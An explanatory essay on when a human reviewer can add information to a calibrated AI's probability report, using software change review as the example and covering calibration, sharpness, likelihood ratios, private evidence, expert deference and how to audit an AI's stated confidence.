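# When a human reviewer adds nothing to a calibrated AI's report: conditions, measurement and review design

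## What a calibrated report says, and what a reviewer could add to it

Human review is a common safeguard on AI systems. An AI assesses a case, and nothing happens until a person has reviewed and approved the assessment. Many of these systems also report their confidence as a probability. If that probability is trustworthy, the person's own opinion can add anything from a great deal to nothing, depending on where the opinion comes from.

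For example, a company might have an AI read every proposed change to its software before the change goes live. About 5% of changes are harmful, meaning they later cause a failure in the running system. The AI gives one change a 20% probability of harm. A human reviewer sees the change and the 20%, and must approve or block the change. We call the stated probability the AI's report, r, and whether the change is harmful the outcome, Y.

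The numbers are invented, but the setting is realistic. Software teams already track a measure similar to the 5%. DORA, a research program on software delivery, uses the "change fail rate", the percentage of deployments that cause failures in production. Meta runs a model called Diff Risk Score that predicts how likely a code change is to cause a production incident, and uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system built around the model has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them.

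### Calibration

An AI is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns probability r, a fraction r turn out true. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the example of a calibrated weather forecaster, for whom 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen in the long run.

Checking this takes a record of past reports and what came of them. Suppose the company has the AI's reports on 10,000 earlier changes, all of which went live, and has since found out which ones did harm. Sorting them by report gives this:

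| AI's report | Changes | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 60 | 5,940 | 1% |
| 5% | 2,800 | 140 | 2,660 | 5% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |

The first column matches the last, so the AI is calibrated. In a real record, the 20% row could easily show 180 or 220 harmful changes by chance, even if the AI were perfectly calibrated. If it showed 350, the AI would be understating the risk, and anyone relying on it would do better to read its "20%" as 35%. The example assumes calibration, but whether real AI systems are calibrated is an empirical question.

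Calibration is a property of the whole group of changes to which the AI gives the same probability. The change on the reviewer's screen is either harmful or not, and the 20% attached to it describes a group of 1,000 changes, of which 200 did harm and 800 didn't. Dawid warns against treating a probability forecast as an estimate of some "objective" probability that belongs to the event. Two people who know different things can therefore give different probabilities for the same change and both be calibrated.

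### Sharpness

An AI that answers "5%" for every change is perfectly calibrated if 500 of the 10,000 changes are harmful. Its table has a single row, so it doesn't help the reviewer decide which changes to worry about. If she went by the report alone, she would have to approve all of them or block all of them.

Statisticians have long known that a calibrated forecast can be uninformative. Dawid mentions a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, describes a "useless forecaster", who repeats your own starting probability back to you, and at the other extreme a perfect forecaster, who says only 0 or 1 and is always right. Between the two, the experts most worth consulting are those whose predictions vary most, since you learn little by asking someone whose answer you can guess.

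The missing quality is sharpness, which is how far calibrated reports move from the base rate (here 5%) towards 0 or 1. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) explain that calibration depends on both the forecasts and the events, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. We can therefore measure sharpness without knowing any outcomes, but for the same reason it is no use by itself. An AI that answered 0% or 100% on every coin toss would be as sharp as possible and wrong about half the time. The 2007 paper's rule is "the sharper the better, subject to calibration". *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) observes that calibration still gets most of the attention. A supplier who shows a customer only a good calibration table has left out how sharp the reports are, which the customer also needs to know.

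Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show how the two qualities fit together by describing forecasting as sorting cases into bins and then labeling each bin. In their example, it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated because their labels match how often it rains in each bin, but only the first has sorted the days.

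The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, measures this difference. It is 0 for the forecaster who sorts and 0.25 for the one who says 50%. The score splits exactly into a part for wrong labels and a part for the variation left inside the bins. For the software AI in the table it is about 0.040, against 0.0475 for the AI that always answers "5%". The gap looks small because harmful changes are rare, so even a forecaster who ignores them all is right most of the time. Neither AI's labels are wrong, so both scores come entirely from variation inside the bins.

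That leftover variation gives a human reviewer room to help. Anyone with the record can correct the labels, for example by relabeling the "70%" cases as 40% if 40% of them came true. When the labels are already right, a reviewer can improve on the AI only by knowing enough to tell some of the 200 harmful changes in the 20% row from some of the 800 harmless ones.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

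The value of a piece of knowledge is easier to state in odds than in probabilities. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 5% chance of harm is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and a 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

Before the AI read this change, the best available figure was the base rate, 1 to 19. Afterwards it was 1 to 4. The AI's evidence has therefore multiplied the odds by 19/4, which is 4.75. This factor is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the change is harmful than if it is harmless. The same figure comes straight out of the table. Of the 500 harmful changes, 200 received a report of 20%, which is 40% of them. Of the 9,500 harmless changes, 800 did, which is 8.4%. Forty divided by 8.4 is 4.75, give or take the rounding. In general,

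$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

and for this change, 1/19 × 4.75 = 1/4.

The other rows work the same way. A report of 50% corresponds to a factor of 19, and a report of 1% to a factor of about 0.19, which lowers the odds. A report of 5% corresponds to a factor of exactly 1, meaning that what the AI found in the change points neither way on balance. The AI that always answers "5%" is useless because its factor is always 1.

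Odds are useful because they keep the strength of the evidence separate from the starting probability. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 4.75 raises a probability of 5% to 20%, and a probability of 50% to 83%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, although the first increase is 15 percentage points and the second is 33.

Risk scores used in practice often hide the base rate. *DRS-OSS* (2025), which describes an open-source counterpart to Meta's score, calls Meta's version a calibrated risk score. But Adams and colleagues explain that it is shown in use as a percentile, so a threshold of "P20" lets through the 20% of changes with the lowest risk, not those with a 20% chance of causing an incident. In their illustration, the model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, which makes a flagged change six times as likely to cause an incident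 as the average change. Its chance of causing one is 0.6% if one change in a thousand causes an incident, and 30% if one in twenty does. A rank is enough to decide which changes to look at first, but somebody has to build the table that converts ranks into probabilities before anyone can treat the score as a report in the sense used here.

### What the reviewer may bring

Suppose the reviewer looks at the change and the 20% and says it seems more like 40%. The remark could reflect a prior, private evidence, or a view of how bad the errors would be.

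A prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing any evidence about the particular case. Suppose one reviewer, Tom, has lived through two bad outages and believes that about 14% of all changes are harmful, or odds of 3 to 19. He takes the AI's evidence at face value and multiplies his odds by 4.75, which gives 3 to 4, or 43%.

Private evidence is information about the case that the reviewer has and the AI's report does not reflect. Another reviewer, Ines, accepts the 5%, but she heard at lunch that a colleague is moving a database tonight, and this change writes to that database. Nobody has put the move in any document the AI can read. Suppose that, among changes the AI puts at 20%, a clash of this kind affects 30% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Her evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds of harm from 1:4 to 3:4, so she also says 43%.

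Ines has split the table's 20% row into two groups. Of the 140 changes with a clash, 60 are harmful (43%), and of the 860 without one, 140 are harmful (16%). The row still averages 20%, so the AI is still calibrated, but Ines has separated riskier changes from safer ones in a way the AI could not.

How much she adds depends on what information the AI already had. If her worry had been that the change came without tests, and the AI had taken that into account, the 4.75 would already reflect the missing tests, and multiplying by a factor for them would count them twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses this overlap as a number from zero to one, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the human knows. Most real cases presumably fall between those extremes, since the reviewer and the AI read much of the same code and each has some information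 the other lacks.

A calibration table can't show how large the overlap is. DeGroot says you should adopt an expert system's probability unchanged if you believe that it has all the relevant information you have and that it processes the information as you would if you had the training. He calls such a system "well calibrated", a much stronger sense of the term than the one the table tests. The AI in the example is calibrated in the table's sense but not in DeGroot's, because it doesn't know about the database.

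The reviewer may also have a view of how bad each kind of error would be, which is separate from how likely the change is to be harmful. At a 20% probability of harm, or odds of 1 to 4, blocking is the better choice if letting a harmful change through would be more than four times as bad as holding up a harmless one. That is probably true for a payment system but probably not for the page with the canteen menu. Two reviewers who agree on the 20% can still decide differently because they have different decision thresholds, the probabilities at which the best action switches.

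Companies that run these systems treat the consequences of a decision as a separate setting. Adams and colleagues report that each organization at Meta sets its own risk threshold according to its appetite for risk. OpenAI has a model that comments on suspected bugs in code, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to decide which comments are worth making. The value of a comment is the probability that the finding is correct times the loss it would prevent, minus the value of the time a person would spend checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. A correct comment can therefore have negative value, as with a typo in somebody's personal research notebook.

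A reviewer can mislead later readers by expressing a view about the consequences of approval as a probability. If she says "more like 40%", she may mean only that she does not want to be the one who approved it. That can be a good reason to block, but it is a bad reason to change the 20%, because the next person to use the number will read it as a statement about the code and may well add a safety margin of their own.

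### Telling a prior from private evidence

Costs are fairly easy to separate from beliefs by asking. A prior and private evidence are harder to separate, and people often confuse them because either can lead someone to say, "I think it's riskier than that." Tom and Ines both said 43%. Economists who model disagreement define the two separately. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) studies advisers who want the same things as the decision maker and differ only in their prior beliefs, which the paper calls differences of opinion. It treats what the advisers then find out separately. In *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2012), each person announces a belief that is a weighted average of a prior and a private signal, so a listener who can see neither part can only partly work out what the speaker knows.

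A reviewer's estimates over a series of cases reveal more than a single estimate does. Because of his prior, Tom triples the AI's odds on every change, turning 1% into about 3% and 50% into 75%, and he would do the same without opening the file. Ines adjusts the AI's estimate according to what she knows about the case, going up to 43% when she knows of a clash and down to 16% when she knows there is none.

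Experience is hard to classify because it can give a reviewer either private evidence or a prior. If twenty years with this codebase let Tom notice that a change touches a module with a hidden dependency, and the AI missed it, he has private evidence, even though both of them could see the code. A feeling that changes tend to go wrong is a prior, and the company's 10,000 recorded outcomes are a better guide to how often they do than Tom's memory. He may not be able to tell which of the two is influencing his judgment.

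A reviewer who accepts that the report is calibrated has no further use for a prior, as a short proof shows, but private evidence remains useful however well calibrated the AI is. Most questions about human review depend on distinguishing the two, including whether a given reviewer adds anything and what to ask of the reviewers who do. If a company heard only "43%" from both Tom and Ines, it couldn't tell that one of them had given it new information about tonight's change.

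## When the reviewer's own opinion should not change the answer

A reviewer who has read the change and seen the AI's report, r = 20%, needs her own probability that the change is harmful before she can decide. Let H be everything else she knows that might bear on the case: what she noticed in the code, what colleagues have told her, her general feeling about Friday releases. The probability she needs is P(Y | r, H), the probability that the change is harmful given both the report and H. For some kinds of H, this probability equals r, so her opinion should not change the answer.

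### The condition

The proof needs two assumptions. One is calibration, which means that P(Y | r) = r. The other is conditional independence: once she knows the report, H no longer helps to predict the outcome, so P(Y | r, H) = P(Y | r). Together they give

$$P(Y \mid r, H) = P(Y \mid r) = r$$

Even a reviewer who is right nine times out of ten when she works alone adds nothing if the report already accounts for whatever makes her right.

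The same result in odds is more useful, because it also covers the cases where the condition fails:

$$\frac{P(Y \mid r,H)}{P(\text{not } Y \mid r,H)} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{P(H \mid Y, r)}{P(H \mid \text{not } Y, r)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of H among changes that received the same report. Under conditional independence, this factor equals 1 and the odds do not change. Conversely, if a calibrated report remains the right answer whatever the value of H, the factor must always equal 1, so conditional independence holds.

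Statisticians have other names for this condition. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) calls a forecaster "conditionally cross-calibrated" if the probability of the event, given everyone's forecasts, equals that forecaster's own. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which a prediction is calibrated with respect to another party's way of grouping cases if learning the group leaves the prediction unchanged. A company can test the condition on past cases, but it helps to know beforehand which reviewers are likely to meet it.

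### A reviewer with only a prior

Tom gives every change he sees a 14% chance of being harmful. Because his estimate is always the same, it can't help tell one change from another, so the factor is 1 and the answer stays at 20%.

The AI's report is a final probability that already includes a prior, so Tom shouldn't finish somewhere else just because he started from 14% rather than 5%. His starting point would matter if the AI had given him a likelihood ratio, because two people with different priors who receive the same likelihood ratio should end up with different probabilities.

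Tom also can't accept the calibration table and keep a prior that differs from the 5% base rate. The average of calibrated reports always equals the base rate, so accepting the table means accepting the 5%. He can reject the table, perhaps because he thinks the company missed failures that took months to appear. That would be a dispute about calibration, which he could settle by finding those failures.

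A reviewer who knows some statistics can make the opposite mistake. She remembers that a positive result on a good test for a rare disease is often a false alarm, because the disease is rare. Harmful changes are rare too, so she lowers the AI's 20% by multiplying its odds by the base rate's odds: 1/4 × 1/19 = 1/76, or a probability of 1.3%. This adjustment is correct for a test result, which doesn't include the base rate. But the AI had already included it when it multiplied 1/19 by 4.75 to get 1/4, so she has counted the rarity of harmful changes twice. In the record, 200 of the 1,000 changes in the 20% row did harm, whereas about 13 would have if 1.3% were right.

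### A reviewer who has seen less than the AI

Often the reviewer has read only part of what the AI read, or has read all of it in a hurry. If A is everything the AI had to go on, her opinion H is then a garbling of A, an idea that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s. This means one could produce H from A by leaving things out and adding noise, without any further information about the outcome Y. A stained photocopy, for example, is a garbling of the original page, and someone who has the original learns nothing more about its subject from the copy. In the same way, H adds nothing about Y once A is known, so P(Y | A, H) = P(Y | A).

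No matter how a person processes A, the result can't carry more information about the outcome than A did. This is the data processing inequality, which Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) list in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* among the basic facts about mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

The reviewer doesn't hold A, though. She holds r, a single number that the AI produced from A, and the argument needs a further condition to get from one to the other: the report must use everything in A that bears on the outcome, so that r = P(Y | A). With that in place, take all the cases that share a given r and a given H. In each of them the probability of harm given A and H is P(Y | A), which is r, so the average over all of them is r too:

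$$P(Y \mid r,H) = E[P(Y \mid A,H) \mid r,H] = E[P(Y \mid A) \mid r,H] = r$$

(E stands for the average over those cases.)

A calibration table does not test this extra condition. An AI might see whether each change came with tests but make poor use of that fact. Suppose it gives 1,000 changes a 20% chance of being harmful. Of these, 400 have no tests, and 120 of those (30%) are harmful. The other 600 have tests, and 80 of those (about 13%) are harmful. In total, 200 of the 1,000 changes are harmful, so the table looks perfect. Yet a reviewer who checked only whether each change had tests could improve on the AI's report, even though she would have seen far less than the AI did.

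Nalisnick and colleagues describe calibration as a scale. A predictor that gives every case the base rate is at the weak end, and one whose stated probability is right for each possible input is at the strong end, which they call ideal calibration. The usual table, which groups cases by stated confidence, is a test of calibration between these two ends.

If Tom reads the same code as the AI and spots a hidden dependency, his judgment is one more way of processing A. His twenty years of experience would add nothing to an ideally calibrated report, but they may add quite a lot to one that is merely calibrated.

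### A reviewer with private evidence

Ines ran the change overnight on a copy of the live system, which the AI could not do, and the run failed. In past records, among changes the AI gave a 20% chance of being harmful, such runs failed for 60% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the odds of harm from 1/4 to 6/4 and the probability from 20% to 60%.

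| Trial run | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Passed | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| All changes reported at 20% | 200 | 800 | 20% |

If the run had passed, she should have gone down to 10%.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain that a person who sees features hidden from the AI can sometimes beat even the best possible predictor built on the AI's inputs. In those cases, better training would not let the AI match that person's accuracy.

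The factor of 6 has to come from changes with the same report. If the company starts giving the AI a brief summary of each trial run, the right factor might be 2, which gives 33%. If the AI gets the full results and makes full use of them, the factor is 1, and using 6 would count the failure twice.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. In the model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, when the overlap is large enough, a person who makes this mistake decides worse after seeing the output of a weak but informative AI than if she had never seen it. Extra information could never worsen her decisions if she weighed the two opinions correctly.

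### Why calibration is not enough

A reviewer can still have something to add when an AI is both calibrated and better than she is. In Blackwell's ordering, one source of information is better than another if you could imitate the weaker source by adding noise to the stronger. Everybody would then rather consult the stronger one, whatever decision they face. Many pairs can't be ranked, since each source may be the better guide for some decisions. DeGroot applies this order to calibrated experts and calls the higher-ranked one "at least as refined".

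He then warns that the less refined expert can still be worth hearing. The order looks at each expert's predictions separately, and what a second expert adds depends on how the two sets of predictions go together. His illustration has two calibrated experts who only ever say 25% or 75%. In sixteen typical cases they do this:

| First expert | Second expert | Cases | Event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
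| 25% | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 75% | 3 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 3 | 0 |
| 75% | 75% | 9 | 9 |

When the first expert says 25%, the event happens in one case out of four, and when he says 75%, it happens in nine out of twelve. The second expert has an identical record, so the two are equally accurate. Their two forecasts together always determine whether the event happens. If both say 25%, for example, the event is certain, though nobody would guess that from the two numbers.

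*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) makes the general point that a calibrated prediction usually stops being calibrated once you also know what somebody else predicted. Even a prediction of 95% may be far off in the cases where the other party disagrees. The exceptions are predictions of 0% and 100%, because a calibrated AI is right every time it makes one, and no further evidence can change that.

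In a second example, two services in the company must use the same data format. Tonight's change may switch one of them to a new format, and another team may be switching the other. The system breaks if exactly one of them switches (the exclusive-or of the two events). Each switch has a 50% chance of happening, independently of the other. The AI can see whether tonight's change makes the first switch, and the reviewer knows whether the other team is making the second. Each of them therefore puts the chance of a break at 50% every night. Both are calibrated, yet their combined information is enough to tell with certainty whether the system will break.

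Kong and Schoenebeck use the coins to illustrate false consensus, in which two people agree immediately without pooling any information. They prove that this problem disappears when the two parties' information is independent given the outcome, because agreement then means that they have combined what they know. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) quantifies the coin example. Learning the second coin doesn't reduce the expected squared error if you haven't seen the first, but reduces it by 1/4, which is all of the error, if you have.

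The coin example is consistent with the conditional-independence result, because a reviewer who knows her own coin and hears "50%" from the AI should still say 50%. Her knowledge adds nothing to the AI's number, but it would settle the answer if combined with the AI's evidence. So even if a company finds that its reviewers add nothing to the report, they might still know something that would matter a great deal if they told the AI, or if the AI showed them what it had found.

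### When the base rate comes back in

A base rate does belong in the calculation when the reviewer's cases differ from those the AI was calibrated on. Across the company, 5% of changes are harmful. But this reviewer handles only the payments team, and a count of that team's past changes shows that 20% were harmful. The AI doesn't know which team a change comes from.

Assume that the evidence behaves as before: a harmful payments change looks to the AI like any other harmful change, and a harmless one like any other harmless one. The factor of 4.75 then survives and only the starting odds are different, 1/4 in place of 1/19. The new odds are 1/4 × 4.75, or about 1.19, and the 20% report becomes 54%. Somebody who has only the report can make the same correction directly:

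$$\text{corrected odds} = \text{odds in the report} \times \frac{\text{base odds among her cases}}{\text{base odds behind the report}}$$

The fraction on the right is also 4.75, but that is a coincidence: the base rate has gone from 5% to 20%, just as the AI's evidence took this change from 5% to 20%. The correction affects every row of the table:

| AI's report | Corrected for a 20% base rate |
|---|---|
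| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 83% |

The fact that this change comes from the payments team is again private evidence, because the report does not reflect it. The reviewer knows how much it matters because somebody counted. If the AI had received the team's name and used it properly, the 20% would need no correction. Tom's 14% is different because it was about all changes, which the record already covers.

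A higher base rate among the reviewer's cases does not call for a correction when the cases were chosen by their report, because this selection does not change the share of harmful changes at each report level. Many companies let the AI approve the changes it considers safe and send people the rest. If reviewers see only the changes with reports of 20% or more, they get 1,200 of the 10,000, and 300 of those are harmful. Their base rate is 25%, five times the company's. Correcting for it would wrongly turn a 20% report into 61%, since the 20% row still contains the same 1,000 changes, of which 200 are harmful.

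The assumption that the evidence behaves as before can also fail. Payments changes may go wrong in ways that leave little trace in the code, which would make the AI's evidence weaker for them and 4.75 too high. No formula can correct for this, so with enough past cases it is better to build a calibration table for payments changes alone.

### Philosophers on deferring to experts

Philosophers have written extensively about the same problem of how to respond to the opinion of someone who knows better, which they call deference. The simplest view is that you should adopt that opinion. Principles of this kind, called Reflection principles, require your probability for something to be x on the supposition that the expert's is x. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats his weather forecaster this way, and he separates the assumption that she has all his information about the weather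 and more from the assumption that she draws the right conclusions from it.

On some definitions, whether an expert is calibrated depends on who is using the report. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, notes that the statistician Dennis Lindley called an expert "probability calibrated" for a particular novice if the novice arrives at the reported figure after updating on the report by the ordinary rules of probability. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* suggests that calibration cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker. By Lindley's definition, as by DeGroot's strong sense of the term, the AI's 20% is calibrated for a reviewer who has only read a summary of the code, but not for Ines.

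Roussos also asks why a layperson's prior should matter at all. Suppose someone opens a weather app and is surprised to see a 30% chance that a hurricane will strike London on Thursday. Under standard Bayesian updating, what they should now believe depends on what they already thought about hurricanes in London, which may be nothing. Roussos proposes that they adopt the forecast's probability directly and then adjust their other beliefs to fit. That is a good description of what Tom should do. However, the proposal treats the expert as ideal, and it has trouble when two experts disagree, because a person can't adopt both probabilities at once, and adopting them in turn leaves them with only the last one. The same difficulty arises when a reviewer has private evidence, because the reviewer is then, in effect, a second expert.

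A stronger version of copying says that an authority's view should replace your own reasons entirely. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends this for human authorities. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) explains what it would mean for AI, then argues against it. The argument for it is that if an authority is reliably more accurate than you, mixing in your own reasons will tend to make you less accurate. That follows if your reasons add nothing once you know the authority's view, but a better track record doesn't show that they add nothing. The AI can be more accurate than Ines on average and still have no information about how the trial run went.

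Lange prefers to treat the AI's output as one reason among others, to be weighed with the user's own. But his rule is close to the view he rejects. The user should defer by default, except in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved itself, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has private evidence, meaning reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. Lange also argues that weighing the AI's output maintains people's skills and gives human oversight a purpose. Those may be good reasons to involve people, but they have no bearing on whether this particular change is harmful.

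Elga says that someone with evidence his adviser lacks should treat the adviser as a "guru". Suppose Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know, gives rain a 5% chance. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, not her 5%. He still trusts her judgment but no longer assumes that she has all his information. One usually has to imagine what a human forecaster would answer, but a reviewer can often give an AI the missing fact and ask again. DeGroot remarks that telling an expert system everything relevant you know is one way to be sure it has all your information. The new answer deserves the same trust only if the AI is also calibrated on cases where people have added facts of that kind.

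Elga thinks both experts and gurus are rare. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Similarly, a reviewer who sees the AI assign a 90% probability of harm to a spelling correction in a comment has evidence that the AI has malfunctioned in this case. The condition also allows for this, because such evidence is part of H.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) starts from a different weakness of copying, which is that nobody can copy a modest expert on every question. A modest expert is unsure whether they are the right person to defer to. Suppose Bob is 80% sure that he is the expert. If you assume that Bob is the expert and copy his opinions, you must be 80% sure that he is the expert. But your assumption also requires you to be certain of it.

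A popular fix is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule permits deference to people whom no one should trust. With two possibilities, it lets you "defer" to someone who always gives the true one a probability of 20%, even though you could do better by tossing a coin.

"Deference Done Better" proposes that "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". You defer to someone if, for any decision, you would rather have it made with their probabilities than with your own. The paper proves that this is equivalent to expecting their estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy, and also to a principle called Total Trust. Total Trust requires that when you learn the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least some level, your estimate is at least that level too.

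When you defer to an expert on only one subject, as people do with weather forecasters and software reviewers, you can trust her without copying her probabilities, even if she has no doubts about herself. An example from Dorst and colleagues has four equally likely situations. In one, the expert says 100% and the event happens. In another, she says 0% and it doesn't happen. In the other two she says 60%, and the event happens in only one of them, so on hearing "60%" you should think 50%.

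If a bet costs 55 cents and pays a dollar when the event happens, you never bet without the expert, because your probability is 50%. If she bets for you over the four situations, she bets three times, spends $1.65 and collects $2, a gain of 35 cents. If you listen to her and then decide for yourself, you bet only when she says 100%, and you gain 45 cents. You were right to prefer her judgment to your own, but you could still add something to it because you weren't committed to copying her exactly.

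This matters for oversight because the proposal compares the expert's decision with the one you would have made without hearing her. A company can be right to prefer the AI to a reviewer working alone and still get better decisions from a reviewer who sees the AI's report, depending on what the reviewer can add. In the betting example, the contribution was knowing that events this expert gives a 60% chance happen half the time, which required no special knowledge of the case. If the AI's reports are calibrated, there is no such correction to make, and a reviewer who trusts the AI and has no private evidence should copy its figure exactly.

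## Checking that the AI's stated confidence can be relied on

The argument for copying the AI's figure assumes that the AI is calibrated. A company has to check this for itself, because the developer has probably published nothing about it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, examined the technical reports for nine recent families of language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All nine families have published results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included calibration results, but later releases dropped them.

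### The audit, in order

The audit starts with a random sample of the cases the reviewer will face. Public benchmarks and the incidents people happen to remember can't replace that sample. If some reports are rare, the company can draw extra cases from those rows of the table without distorting the comparison, but overall averages then need weights to undo the extra sampling. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used weights this way to test how GPT-4o sorts questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, some of which hardly ever come up.

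The company must also define exactly what counts as the report, including the prompt, the scale and the way software extracts the confidence score. Yorke compared eight reasonable set-ups of the same model. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another. The company therefore learns little about one set-up by auditing another.

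Someone who hasn't seen the AI's report then has to find out what happened in each case. A second copy of the AI is a poor choice for this. On 191 of about 1,200 questions in Yorke's test, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. Leaving out the cases that are hard to settle is also a poor choice, because it inflates the AI's measured accuracy. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed.

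Blocked changes are a particular problem because they never go live, so nobody learns whether they would have done harm. The company can run a random share of them on a copy of the live system, or have engineers investigate them in depth. Otherwise its record stops growing at exactly the high-risk reports that matter most. (Questions whose answers nobody can check need different methods altogether.)

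With outcomes in hand, the company can compare reports with frequencies. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The model chose open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, stated a probability for each, and then tried to solve them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained:

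| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine open problems but had predicted about 54. The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Here it is 51 percentage points. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can bring this error close to zero by always stating its overall accuracy, so the audit should also include the Brier score. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

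The stated chances ranked the problems much better than they matched the actual success rates. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. This measure, called AUROC, is 50% for guesswork and 100% for perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the stated chances, so an AI can have a good AUROC and terrible calibration.

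If the AI's stated confidence ranks the reports usefully but the numbers are wrong, the company can recalibrate by relabeling the reports from the record, as described earlier. It should fit the correction on one part of the record and test it on another. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had AI agents estimate whether a patch written by the same model would solve a programming task. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the patches worked. Fitting a simple curve from stated to observed rates cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, and recalibrating doesn't change the ranking, so most of the corrected estimates must lie close to 35%, which makes the AI calibrated but with very little sharpness.

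The company needs to repeat these checks whenever the model or the workload changes. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 had, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones as a result. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about financial documents. Claude Fable 5 answered 89.4% correctly when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 77.9% when it held all the others too. A calibration table built on folders of relevant documents would mislead a company whose folders also hold irrelevant ones, unless the model's confidence fell by as much as its accuracy. If only the base rate has shifted, the odds correction given earlier may be enough.

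### How many cases high confidence takes

A company that lets changes through at "99% safe" wants to know that no more than 1% of them fail. Suppose it checks 300 such changes and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean cases in a row would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. With 95% confidence, then, the rate is below about 1%, and the 300 clean cases can't show more than that. As a rule of thumb, *n* cases without an error bound the error rate at 3/*n*. Showing that "99.9% safe" is true takes about 3,000 clean cases, and "99.99%" takes 30,000.

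Those figures assume no failures. An AI that fails exactly 1% of the time will typically fail three times in 300 cases, and three failures are compatible with a rate of up to about 2.6%. The 300 cases must also be reasonably independent, because 300 near-identical edits to a settings file are closer to one case than to 300.

The company in the example has 6,000 changes in its 1% row, of which 60 did harm, so the true rate of harm there is probably between 0.75% and 1.25%. Few audits have that much data at the top of the scale. Khaitan and colleagues' highest band contained only one problem. Their overall success rate of 10.3% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 18.5%, but even the upper end is far below the model's average stated confidence of 61.7%.

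The shortage of past cases matters most when errors could do great harm. If letting a harmful change through is a thousand times as bad as holding up a harmless one, the company should block any change with at least about a 0.1% probability of being harmful. With a record of 300 clean cases, the company can't tell whether a change is above or below that threshold.

### Weak groups inside a calibrated band

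A large sample can still hide groups where the AI is overconfident, like the changes without tests in the earlier example. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. It answers 800 of them without error but gets only half of the other 200 right. The table shows perfect calibration at 90%, even though all 100 errors are in the second group.

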